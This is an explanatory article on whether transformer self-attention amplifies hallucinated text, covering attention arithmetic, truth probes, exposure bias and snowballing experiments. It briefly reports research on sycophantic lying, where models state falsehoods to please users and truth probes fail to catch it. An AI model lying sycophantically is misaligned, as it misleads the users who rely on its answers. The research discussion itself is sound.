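# Self-attention and the weight given to hallucinated text in transformer models

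## How a transformer reads the text it has already written

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it then picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Self-attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one place in the text to another.

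Language models sometimes produce statements that are false or that are not supported by a document they were given, which researchers call hallucination. Once written, a false statement becomes part of the text from which the model predicts everything that follows. Self-attention might therefore amplify falsehoods, with one invented detail attracting attention and leading to others. Whether it does depends partly on how attention works and partly on what "amplify" means.

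### Generation, token by token

Suppose a user pastes in a passage saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and asks the model to name the capital. The prompt is a list of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, and the answer extends it with xₙ₊₁, xₙ₊₂ and so on. A language model treats the probability of a text as a product, P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), in which each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. If the model writes "Sydney", the probability of every later token depends on that token, just as it depends on "Canberra" in the passage.

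When a transformer chooses a token, its next input is that token without the probability the model gave it. The input is the same whether "Sydney" had a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. The internal vectors at the previous position can still hold traces of the uncertainty, which later positions can access through attention.

### One attention head, step by step

Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. In the original transformer, the residual stream had 512 numbers, and each layer had eight heads that worked with vectors of 64 numbers each.

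At position i, one head does the following.

1. It multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Queries and keys settle where the head reads. Values are what it reads there.
2. It takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key of every position and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key. Without the division, scores would grow with d: for independent components with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d.
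3. It sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. This is the causal mask, and it stops a position from reading its own future.
4. It applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights. They lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.
5. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, passes the sum through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

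Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values into the matrices Q, K and V, and write steps 2 to 5, up to the output matrix, for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Suppose the model has written "Sydney" and is about to produce another token. One head gives the false token "Sydney" a score of 2, the true token "Canberra" a score of 1, and ten other tokens a score of 0 each. The last column adds a second "Sydney" with the same score as the first.

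| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight, one "Sydney" | Weight, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" (false) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 per copy, 0.54 together |
| "Canberra" (true) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Each of ten others | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The repetition reduces the weight on "Canberra" by more than a quarter, although its score has not changed, because all the weights must add up to 1. This is the simplest way attention could amplify a falsehood, but the arithmetic would be the same if "Sydney" were the true answer. Repeating "Canberra" would also raise its combined weight, but because its score is lower, it would take three mentions to narrowly outweigh one of "Sydney". The example does not explain why a head would score "Sydney" higher in the first place, since the scores of 2 and 1 are assumed. In a real model, the scores result from training, and two copies of a word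 would rarely score exactly alike.

### What the cache does and does not record

Recomputing every key and value at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. *Moment-KV* (2026), which proposes a way to compress that cache, describes how the keys and values are computed. Prompt tokens P have keys PW_K and values PW_V, and a generated token xₜ has key xₜW_K and value xₜW_V, using the same matrices. The software adds the new key and value to the cache, and the next query attends to all the entries.

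Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculate that each token's cache entry takes up 800 KB in the 13-billion-parameter OPT model. The entry consists of two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number. These vectors fill the whole entry, so it has no separate field to record whether a user supplied the token, whether the model made it up, or whether it is false.

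A token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it, as Kwon and colleagues point out, so the same word has different vectors in the passage and in the answer. These vectors depend only on the text, so if an experimenter types a false sentence where the model's answer would go, the network computes the same vectors (apart from rounding) as if it had generated the sentence itself. Experimenters can therefore use planted falsehoods in place of ones the model fabricated. However, they may plant a sentence that the model would hardly ever have produced, and its vectors can reflect how badly it fits the text before it.

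A transformer has no separate field for the source or truth of a text, but a trained network may encode either in its vectors. Chat software provides information about source by putting a header before each message that names the sender's role. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text under the assistant's, the user's and the system's header in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the internal vectors clearly distinguished the assistant's message from the others. Only seven models, all among those 13, could say when asked that the message was their own. Even in these models, the distinction depends on the header rather than on who actually wrote the text, which may not have been the model.

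Without a header or some other delimiter, the distinction is fragile. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) tested messages in which a user pastes a text and then types a comment below it. Every model tested worked some of the comment into its edited version of the text. Separating the two with a blank line did not help significantly, but explicit boundary markers did in 19 of 20 models. A model can also learn a shortcut in place of the distinction. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models that seemed to respect the system's instructions were favouring whatever was closest to the start of the text. *ASIDE* (2025) builds the distinction into the architecture by rotating the embedding of every data token and leaving instruction tokens unchanged. This works because a system's designers can decide in advance which channel carries data. It can't be used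 to mark hallucinations in the same way, because nobody can decide in advance which of a model's sentences will be true.

The evidence on truth comes from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. Many probes find a direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced such a direction in a one-layer transformer without building in any notion of truth. The network first memorised which attribute goes with which subject, and later learned to compare the attribute it predicted with the one in the text. "True" here means only "agrees with what the training data usually says". In full-sized models, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found truth directions reliable mainly for recalled facts, and much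 less reliable where judging a statement takes intermediate computation, as checking a model's own reasoning would. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth work on most others but fail on sycophantic lying, where a false statement serves to please the user.

So the architecture does not settle whether attention treats false text like true text. It does not label text as true or false, though training may teach the model a partial label. The presence of a signal also does not show that any attention head uses it. Six of the models that Li and colleagues examined contained a signal identifying their own messages but still could not recognise those messages.

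### Weight is not influence

For several reasons, the 0.37 in the table does not measure how much of the next prediction is due to "Sydney".

The value vector may be small. If the value of "Sydney" has length 0.2 and that of "Canberra" length 1, their weighted contributions have lengths of about 0.07 and 0.14, so the token with the larger weight contributes half as much. This is possible because where a head reads and what it moves from there are separate operations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows this by rewriting the formula. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so one head can also cancel another. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that read information and write back its negative, apparently to clear it. Such a head could make "Sydney" less likely by putting a heavy weight on it. Later layers can override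 the outputs of both heads with parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's trained weights.

Even a head that gives "Sydney" no weight may still be influenced by it indirectly. By the time the model predicts a token, the positions after "Sydney" have already attended to it, and their keys and values carry some of its information. The head may get that information by attending to those later positions.

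In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly in text classifiers. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could yield the same prediction, and concluded that the weights do not explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation need not be the only one possible. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone.

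Newer studies tend to check attention weights against the results of an intervention. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the average weight on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with one billion parameters. They seemed to get worse in a larger Llama, and in OPT the gains and losses roughly balanced. The finding may not hold generally, because the models were small, the Llama results rest on two random seeds each, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in weight only at short distances. The study is still direct evidence that attention weight can move without a matching change in behaviour.

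Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) are more hopeful about attention weights in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They define a passage's influence as the drop in the log-probability of the model's original answer when the passage is deleted from the context. Such a deletion is called ablation, a term that also covers switching off a head or a layer, usually by setting its output to zero. Attention averaged over all heads predicted the effect of deletion well for some models and badly for others. But when the researchers used sample ablations to learn how much each head should count, the weighted combination did about as well as running many new ablations. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but it takes interventions such as ablation to identify the heads that carry it.

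Ablation can mislead because a text with a part missing, or a network with a disabled attention head, may behave oddly just because training never produced anything like it. Activation patching avoids some of this by replacing an internal state in one run with the state from another. Li and colleagues ran the same message once under the assistant's header and once under the user's. They then overwrote eight directions per layer in the first run's internal vectors with the values from the second. In all seven configurations tested, the rate at which the model attributed the message to itself, by answering "you", fell to 0.07 or less. Patching eight random directions changed the rate by at most 0.15. The reverse patch, which should make a model attribute a user's message to itself, closed from 9 to 126 per cent of the gap between the two answers. Removing a state can thus reliably eliminate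 a behaviour even though inserting the state may restore it only in part, so researchers making a causal claim should state which of the two they did.

### Two senses of hallucination, three claims about attention

"Hallucination" covers two kinds of failure. In the first, which *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls contextual hallucination, a model is given a document and writes something that is neither in the document nor inferable from it. In the second, the model states something false about the world, perhaps because its training data were outdated or incomplete.

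If the pasted passage wrongly said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a summary that repeated the mistake would be faithful to the source but false. One that silently corrected it to Canberra would be true, but would count as a hallucination when judged against the source. This matters for attention because the remedies for the two kinds of error can conflict. Making a model attend more closely to its source should reduce departures from the source, but may well increase factual errors when the source is wrong.

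The suspicion that attention amplifies hallucinated text also contains more than one claim, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Equal reading:** attention reads false text as readily as true text. To test this, an experimenter swaps a true statement for a false one, keeps everything else fixed and compares what the heads do with each.
- **Extra weight:** attention gives false text more weight than true text. The comparison has to hold position, length and number of mentions constant, since all of these affect the weights by themselves. A weaker test stays within false text, as when *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) correlates the attention on a false claim with wrong answers.
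- **Further errors:** reading false text causes mistakes that the model would otherwise not make, an effect known as snowballing when one false claim leads to others. Only a second run can show this, with the false text removed or corrected.

None of these claims implies the next. A falsehood can mislead a model even when its attention weight is ordinary. A head may also give a falsehood extra weight and use that information to shift the prediction away from it. And the errors in a text may all come from one gap in the model's knowledge, in which case deleting the first error would not prevent the others.

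## What the theory predicts about false text in the context

A model that has written that Sydney is the capital of Australia may go on to describe the city's parliament. Theorists have proposed several ways the first mistake could cause the second. They study very simple networks, or probability distributions with no network at all, so their results show only that a false token could lead to more false output. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does in trained models.

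A model's first mistake can be explained without attention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and prove that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, will produce some even if its training data contain none, as long as its probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, such a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes neither a transformer nor next-word prediction. Attention can therefore explain only errors beyond this minimum, such as those that follow from an earlier one.

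### Associative memory

An associative memory retrieves a stored item from a partial cue. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) suggests that language models recall facts this way, with words in the context as the cues. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but if the sentence before it says that the tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 answers "Chicago". Jiang and colleagues call this context hijacking. They tested it on 21,919 prompts, each with a true and a false answer, by adding up to five copies of an instruction not to think of the false answer. In GPT-2, Llama 2 and two versions of Gemma, a single copy made the false answer more likely than the true one on many more prompts, and further copies added to the effect.

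Hijacking is evidence that mentioning an answer makes a model more likely to give it, and mentioning the true answer helped the models. None of these insertions is a false statement, so hijacking isn't evidence about falsehood. Copying doesn't fully explain the effect, because mentioning France also pushed the models towards "French".

Jiang and colleagues invented a task to see how a transformer could behave like this. Each token represents one combination of m yes-or-no properties, so there are 2ᵐ tokens. Each example has a randomly chosen target token and a context of other tokens, each drawn with probability proportional to exp(−D/β). D is the number of properties on which the token differs from the target, and β controls how quickly the probability falls as D grows. The network has to name the target, which does not appear in the context. A harder version mixes in random tokens as noise.

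The network has one attention layer, without residual connections or a feed-forward network. The main theorem is that some choice of weights solves the noise-free task with arbitrarily small error, provided that m is at least 3 and the context is long enough. In the proof, the query and key matrices are zero, so all attention scores are equal and each of the L positions in the context gets a weight of 1/L. Attention therefore counts how often each token occurs. The value matrix gives every candidate answer a score equal to the share of context tokens that differ from it in exactly one property.

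An invented example shows how this can go wrong. With three properties there are eight tokens, from 000 to 111. Suppose the target is 000 and the context is 001, 010, 100, 110. Three of the four context tokens are one step from 000, so it scores 3/4, higher than any other candidate. Adding 110, 101 and 011, which are all one step from 111, lowers the score of 000 to 3/7 and raises that of 111 from 1/4 to 4/7, so the network outputs 111.

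Every position had the same attention weight throughout. In the softmax example with "Sydney" and "Canberra", the false token began with a higher score, but here the wrong answer scores higher only because more cues support it. Misleading tokens can therefore cause an error even when each gets no more weight than any other token.

The construction also resembles what training produces. When Jiang and colleagues put the value matrix from the proof into trained one-layer networks, accuracy did not fall significantly. However, trained networks did not always use uniform attention. In a variant where tokens form clusters and the informative tokens come from the target's cluster, the networks learned to give more weight to that cluster, which filters out noise. The same mechanism could in principle protect a model from misleading text.

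Another test mixed the contexts of two targets, and the network's answer shifted from the first target to the second as the second's share of the context grew. Jiang and colleagues compare this to hijacking, but the comparison is limited because tokens near a target in their task are always evidence for it. Changing the answer is therefore correct when most of the evidence changes, whereas a hijacking phrase such as "not in Chicago" is no evidence for Chicago. The task also lacks word order and negation, both of which a deeper network could use. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma did take account of "not" to some extent.

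### Subsequence association

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look at combinations of cues. They count as hallucination any content that departs from the facts or from the context provided. A subsequence is a selection of tokens in their original order, not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence s in the input and a subsequence o in the output is

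Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output | s in the input) / P(o in the output)].

If Ψ is log 5, the presence of s makes o five times as likely. In one example, a model has to name a successful singer born in New York and has already produced "El". Elvis Crespo would be a correct answer, but the wrong answer, Elton John, becomes more likely if the text includes a statement that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, because Elton John wrote songs for that film.

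If the associations act independently, they add up:

log P(o | input) = log P(o) + the sum of Ψ(o, s) over all subsequences s in the input.

If one cue makes a false name five times as likely and another makes it three times as likely, the two together would make it fifteen times as likely. The model produces the false name when its associations outweigh those of the correct name. Sun and colleagues explain snowballing in the same terms, saying that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with a false outcome. They offer this as intuition, without a proof.

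The independence assumption can't hold exactly, since enough cues would push the probability above 1. The definition depends only on whether a subsequence is present, so a second copy of a false sentence adds only the longer subsequences that span both copies. In the network of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, every copy adds to the count. Sun and colleagues prove that after l layers a transformer can represent subsequences of fewer than 2ˡ tokens in nearly orthogonal directions, but this does not imply that trained transformers do so.

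Their experiments provide some evidence that it does. For each hallucination, they searched for the half of the prompt's tokens most strongly associated with it, then replaced the other half with random tokens or with text from another model. The hallucination recurred 46.5 per cent of the time on average in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo. When they chose the tokens by attention weight instead, the rates were 19.8 and 24.0 per cent. The comparison favours their method, which searches for this kind of recurrence, but it fits the earlier point that weight and influence can differ.

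Olmo's training data are public, so Sun and colleagues could also check where the associations came from. They counted how often documents with the triggering tokens also contained the hallucinated ones. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with the rate at which the trigger reproduced the hallucination. But all of these triggers were in the user's prompt, so the result does not show that a model's own fabricated tokens can act as triggers.

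### Exposure bias

During training, a language model predicts each token from the genuine text that precedes it. During generation, it continues from its own output. This mismatch is called exposure bias. One bad token may produce a context unlike anything in the training data, which would make another bad token more likely, and so on. A self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers has the same problem if it drifts towards the edge of the road, where the human drivers never went.

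Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, use a bound from the theory of imitation learning. If a model's average error per token is ε when it reads genuine text, its total error over T generated tokens lies between Tε and T²ε. The total is Tε if no error affects another, and T²ε in the worst case, where an error at any of the T tokens causes errors in up to T later tokens. For 100 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 100.

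To find out where a real model falls, Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. They used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, to approximate the true distribution. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length but stayed far below the worst case. It exceeded Tε by 61 per cent when the model always took the most probable token and by 39 per cent when it sampled, whereas the upper bound allows hundreds of times Tε for the longest texts.

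He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had found a much smaller effect. They had a transformer continue either genuine text or its own. If exposure bias is serious, genuine text should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow as the starting text gets longer. For starting texts of 20 to 60 tokens, the advantage was below 1 per cent on five automatic measures of quality and diversity, and it hardly grew with length. Even after shuffled words, the model went back to writing fairly good sentences. The two findings may be compatible, since an effect that builds up over 512 tokens could still be tiny at 60.

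Neither study measured whether the generated text was true. Arora and colleagues count a departure from the reference model's probabilities as an error, so a common misconception that both models share does not count as one. He and colleagues rely largely on overlap with genuine text, which a wrong date in a well-formed sentence would barely reduce. A model could therefore recover its grammar in these tests and still get facts wrong.

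Recent theory suggests that this kind of error amplification is not built into next-token prediction, contrary to what Yann LeCun and some other researchers have suspected. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), ordinary training can avoid amplification entirely if some setting of the model's weights matches the true distribution. If none does, amplification is still avoidable in principle, but there is a limit to how far any efficient algorithm can reduce it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists architecture, data and optimisation among the possible causes of the amplification observed in practice. Exposure bias could therefore involve attention, but the limit on efficient algorithms does not depend on it.

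*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) argues that a transformer often roughly preserves a small deviation from layer to layer. A false claim would then persist in what follows, neither fading nor growing rapidly. The argument depends on an assumption about how the network responds to small changes, and other deviations may behave differently.

### What an ideal predictor would do

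A model may also make more errors after a false claim because it correctly predicts that more will follow. Careless or misinformed writers tend to make several mistakes in one document, and a model that predicts documents well will have learned this.

In an invented collection, 90 per cent of documents are reliable and get 5 per cent of their claims wrong, while the other 10 per cent are unreliable and get 50 per cent wrong. Errors occur independently within each document. Before reading a document, an ideal predictor gives its first claim a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095 of being false. Unreliable documents contribute 0.05 of that 0.095, so after one false claim the probability that the document is unreliable rises from 10 to 53 per cent. The next claim is then false with probability 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.05, or about 0.29.

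| Claims so far | Probability that the document is unreliable | Probability that the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| One true | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| One false | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Two false | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The predictor is four times as likely to produce a false claim after a false one as after a true one, even though its inference is correct. In a transformer, attention supplies the relevant evidence from the context. A different architecture that predicted equally well would behave the same way.

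When this predictor samples from its own predictions, the documents it generates have the same statistics as the collection. On average, 9.5 per cent of the claims at each position are false, though the errors cluster in some documents. An error rate that rises through the text therefore needs another explanation, such as exposure bias or later claims that are harder to get right.

An inference that is sensible when a model predicts other people's documents can be wrong when the model writes its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. If the model itself picks box 1 at random, the same calculation makes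 it certain that the prize is there, although the chance is still one half.

The error comes from a hidden variable, the location of the prize, that determined the expert's choice but not the model's. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own choices as interventions. In causal inference, an intervention carries no information about what would normally have caused the choice, so the probability of a prize stays at one half. In the invented documents, the probability of another error would likewise stay at 0.095 after a false claim that the model had made up. This would stop errors from clustering but would not lower their average number.

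Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to language models in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. If a model does not know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell", its context then contains the claim that Maxwell is the author. In the training data, people who made such claims had usually seen the paper, so the model treats its guess as information and builds on it.

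The Maxwell model treats its own claim as true and elaborates on it, while the predictor in the table treats the claim as false and predicts errors on other subjects as well. There is some evidence that models infer reliability from the context. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained probes on the internal vectors of the chat model Alpaca and could predict from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) placed ten questions with answers of varying truthfulness in the context. After untruthful answers, GPT-4 became much less consistent in its truthfulness, though its average score changed little. When the context held many untruthful examples, GPT-4 followed them and the other models did not, perhaps because only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

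Douglas and colleagues argue that more training on the same kind of data would not solve the Maxwell problem, because the model already predicts that data correctly. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own output removes the delusion in the limit. Their experiments used small networks that played simple games. The problem should be smaller in chat models than in base models, because chat models go through reinforcement learning on their own answers. But this training should also reduce exposure bias, which makes the explanations hard to separate.

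Model size may be more informative. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) finds that answers become less reliable as they go on, more so in larger models, and attributes this to the models' conditioning on their own output. The ideal-predictor argument would suggest a stronger effect in better predictors. The decline within an answer is harder to reconcile with that argument, given the constant 9.5 per cent.

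### Telling the explanations apart

Showing that a false claim causes later errors would confirm the further-errors claim, but it would not show that attention is at fault. If an experimenter replaced a false claim with a true one in the invented documents, even the ideal predictor's error probability would drop from 0.29 to 0.07.

Matched insertions are more useful. An experimenter could add either "Sydney is the capital of Australia" or "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" and compare the answers that follow. Both sentences should mislead a memory that counts cues, since both mention Sydney, but the true one should not mislead an ideal predictor. The experimenter could also add a falsehood on an unrelated subject, such as the boiling point of mercury. It contains no cue for Sydney but suggests an unreliable source, so it should cause more mistakes about Australia only if the model infers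 how reliable the source is.

Another option is to replace one error with another. If later mistakes come from associations, replacing "Sydney" with "Melbourne" should make them concern Melbourne. A predictor that has inferred that the source is unreliable should keep making mistakes at the same rate, because the text it's relying on is still wrong. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) found that replacing the first error halved the number of later ones whether or not the replacement was true, which an inference about reliability can't explain by itself.

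Finally, researchers can change the architecture while keeping the training data the same. Both the ideal-predictor argument and the exposure-bias bound apply to any network that predicts text, so they give no reason to expect a large difference. If attention itself makes models vulnerable to misleading cues, a network without it should be less vulnerable. *From Architecture to Output* reports that Mamba models, which have no attention, were less vulnerable than Pythia transformers but failed to recall facts unaided just as often. Such a comparison needs careful controls, because a network that is worse at reading its context will also be harder to mislead.

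## Experiments on fabricated facts in a model's own answers

Four studies have examined what happens after a model states something false in its own answer. The oldest, a peer-reviewed conference paper, introduced the term "snowballing". The other three are 2026 preprints: *From Architecture to Output*, by Md. Rejaul Korim Sadi and two colleagues, and two single-author papers, Kushal Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* and Akarlar's *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*.

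All four experiments are relevant to the claim that false text causes further errors, but none isolates the role of attention. They change or observe the text, the choice of the next token or the whole residual stream, all of which also involve the rest of the network.

### False claims that a model can recognise

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, investigated whether models make things up only when they lack knowledge. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, the models had to say whether a number was prime, and it always was. In the second, they had to say whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and studied at a certain university, and none ever had. In the third, they were given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and had to say whether any series of flights connected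 two particular cities, and none ever did.

With this design, a wrong answer requires a false justification that is easy to check. For example, one GPT-4 output stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked the model about each false claim in a new session, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. If the new answer contradicted the claim, they counted the claim as a snowballed hallucination.

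GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 95.67 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40 per cent of the time. That first token is often little more than a guess. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are correct, a transformer cannot test large numbers for primality or trace routes through large networks in the computation it does for one token.

| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | False claims it recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | False claims it recognised |
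|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 69% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. (The 69 per cent reported for senators does not match the printed counts, 98 of 153, which give 64 per cent.) In the conference version, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters, which recognised 94 per cent.

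Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models kept their explanations consistent with the answer already in the context. The recognition rates are the main evidence for this. The false justifications are weaker evidence, because no true factorisation could support the claim that a prime number is not prime.

One weakness of the recognition test is that catching an error always means answering "No". On the prime numbers, "No" is also the wrong answer to the original question, so a model that always said "No" would get every question wrong and then recognise every error. GPT-4 came close to that pattern, getting 75 per cent of the questions wrong and recognising 93 per cent of those errors. Always saying "No" can't explain the results on the other two tasks, where the original mistake is a "Yes", but a model might still tend to reject any specific claim it is asked to check. Asking about real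 flights and true facts about senators would have shown how often the models reject true claims.

Zhang and colleagues also did not change the first token and let the model continue. Their closest experiment added "Let's think step by step" to the question, which moves the answer to the end of the response. ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60 to 9 per cent and GPT-4's from 83 to 4 per cent. This may be because the models were no longer justifying a wrong answer they had already given, but they also had many more tokens in which to compute the right one. GPT-4 identified 55 of the 58 remaining false claims as false.

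In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues report that the effect persists with beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, and with more random sampling. They also tried harder questions, each combining three of the original kind. GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, even with step-by-step prompting. Many newer models reason by default before they answer, so a wrong guess in the first token should now be less common.

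### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues ran the missing experiment by changing the first false claim in an answer and letting the model continue. They asked three chat models 200 obscure questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, ALLaM-2-7B and Qwen3.6-27B, which reasons before answering. Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a wrong fact and added at least one claim that built on it. The researchers dropped 17 of these because the model had hedged or refused, which left 111.

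One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then gave him an employer and a city where he demonstrated the lamp. The researchers replaced the name with the correct one, Ichisuke Fujioka, cut everything after it, and had the model continue. In another run, they used a different wrong name, Shoichi Tanaka. They also asked the question again with no earlier answer in the context. Two annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or did not support.

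When the correct fact replaced the fabricated one, the share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent, and the average number of such errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. These figures exclude five answers that the model refused to continue. The continuations did not get shorter. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors just as much. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both versions, 45 per cent had a later error after the correct fact and 39 per cent after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). When asked the question alone, the models answered correctly in 2 of the 111 cases.

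This counts against one explanation of snowballing, that the model knows the truth but its earlier mistake stops it from using that knowledge. If that were so, the model should be able to use what it knows when given the correct fact, but not when given another wrong one. It should also answer correctly when nothing wrong comes first. The sample is small, but a large advantage for the correct fact looks unlikely. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 5 points in favour of the correct fact to 18 points in favour of the wrong one. Most of the answers came from ALLaM, though. Of the 14 usable answers from Qwen, three had an error with the correct fact and seven with the wrong one.

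The result does not refute Zhang and colleagues. The questions were so obscure that the models rarely knew the answer, so they had little knowledge to suppress. Zhang and colleagues also asked about the later claim, such as whether 13 divides 9677, whereas Sadi and colleagues reworded the original question and never tested whether the models could recognise the later claims as false. Because Sadi and colleagues had selected answers that were already wrong, and the models always picked the most probable token, the models were likely to get the reworded question wrong too.

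The fall from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent probably overstates the influence of the first fact. The researchers chose original answers that each contained claims built on an error, but did not select the new continuations this way. Some improvement would therefore be likely even if the first fact had no influence. A fairer control would keep the original wrong fact and sample a new continuation. Sadi and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that some of the original errors may be independent fabrications that a new text happens to produce less often.

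The second annotator's scores give much the same result, a fall from 97.2 to 50.0 per cent. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before scoring but report six departures from their plan. One was to replace their own questions with SimpleQA because the originals produced at most one usable error.

The similar results for true and false replacements do not support the equal-reading claim, because a model that has never learned who built the lamp has no information to distinguish Fujioka from Tanaka. Testing the claim would require facts that the model has learned.

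### How well one false claim predicts the next

Chakrabarti looked for patterns in unaltered answers. Models of several sizes wrote long answers to 401 open-ended prompts, and a version of Claude with web search split each answer into single claims and checked them. A claim counts as a hallucination here if the search found no support for it. The table covers pairs of consecutive claims in answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims.

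| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | After an unsupported one | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti takes the rising ratio to mean that fabrications become more self-perpetuating as models grow. Yet from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the two rates stays at about 20 percentage points. The ratio keeps rising only because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. The smallest model could not have had a ratio above 1.35, because 74 per cent of the claims it made after a supported one were unsupported.

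The ratios also do not show that one false claim causes the next. Suppose half of a model's answers are on hard topics, where 80 per cent of its claims are false, and half are on easy topics, where 20 per cent are false. Even if no claim affects another, the next claim is false 68 per cent of the time after a false claim and 32 per cent after a true one, a ratio of 2.1, which is higher than any in the table. Leaving out answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong removes the most extreme topics, but the rest can still differ a lot in difficulty. The ideal predictor described earlier would produce the same clustering.

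### Whether larger models are less reliable

Chakrabarti claims in the abstract that bigger language models are less reliable. The argument is based on how the error rate changes between the start and the end of an answer. In models of nearly every size, claims later in an answer were less often supported. According to the paper, this degradation grows up to 39-fold with model size, while the error rate at the start falls by a factor of up to seven.

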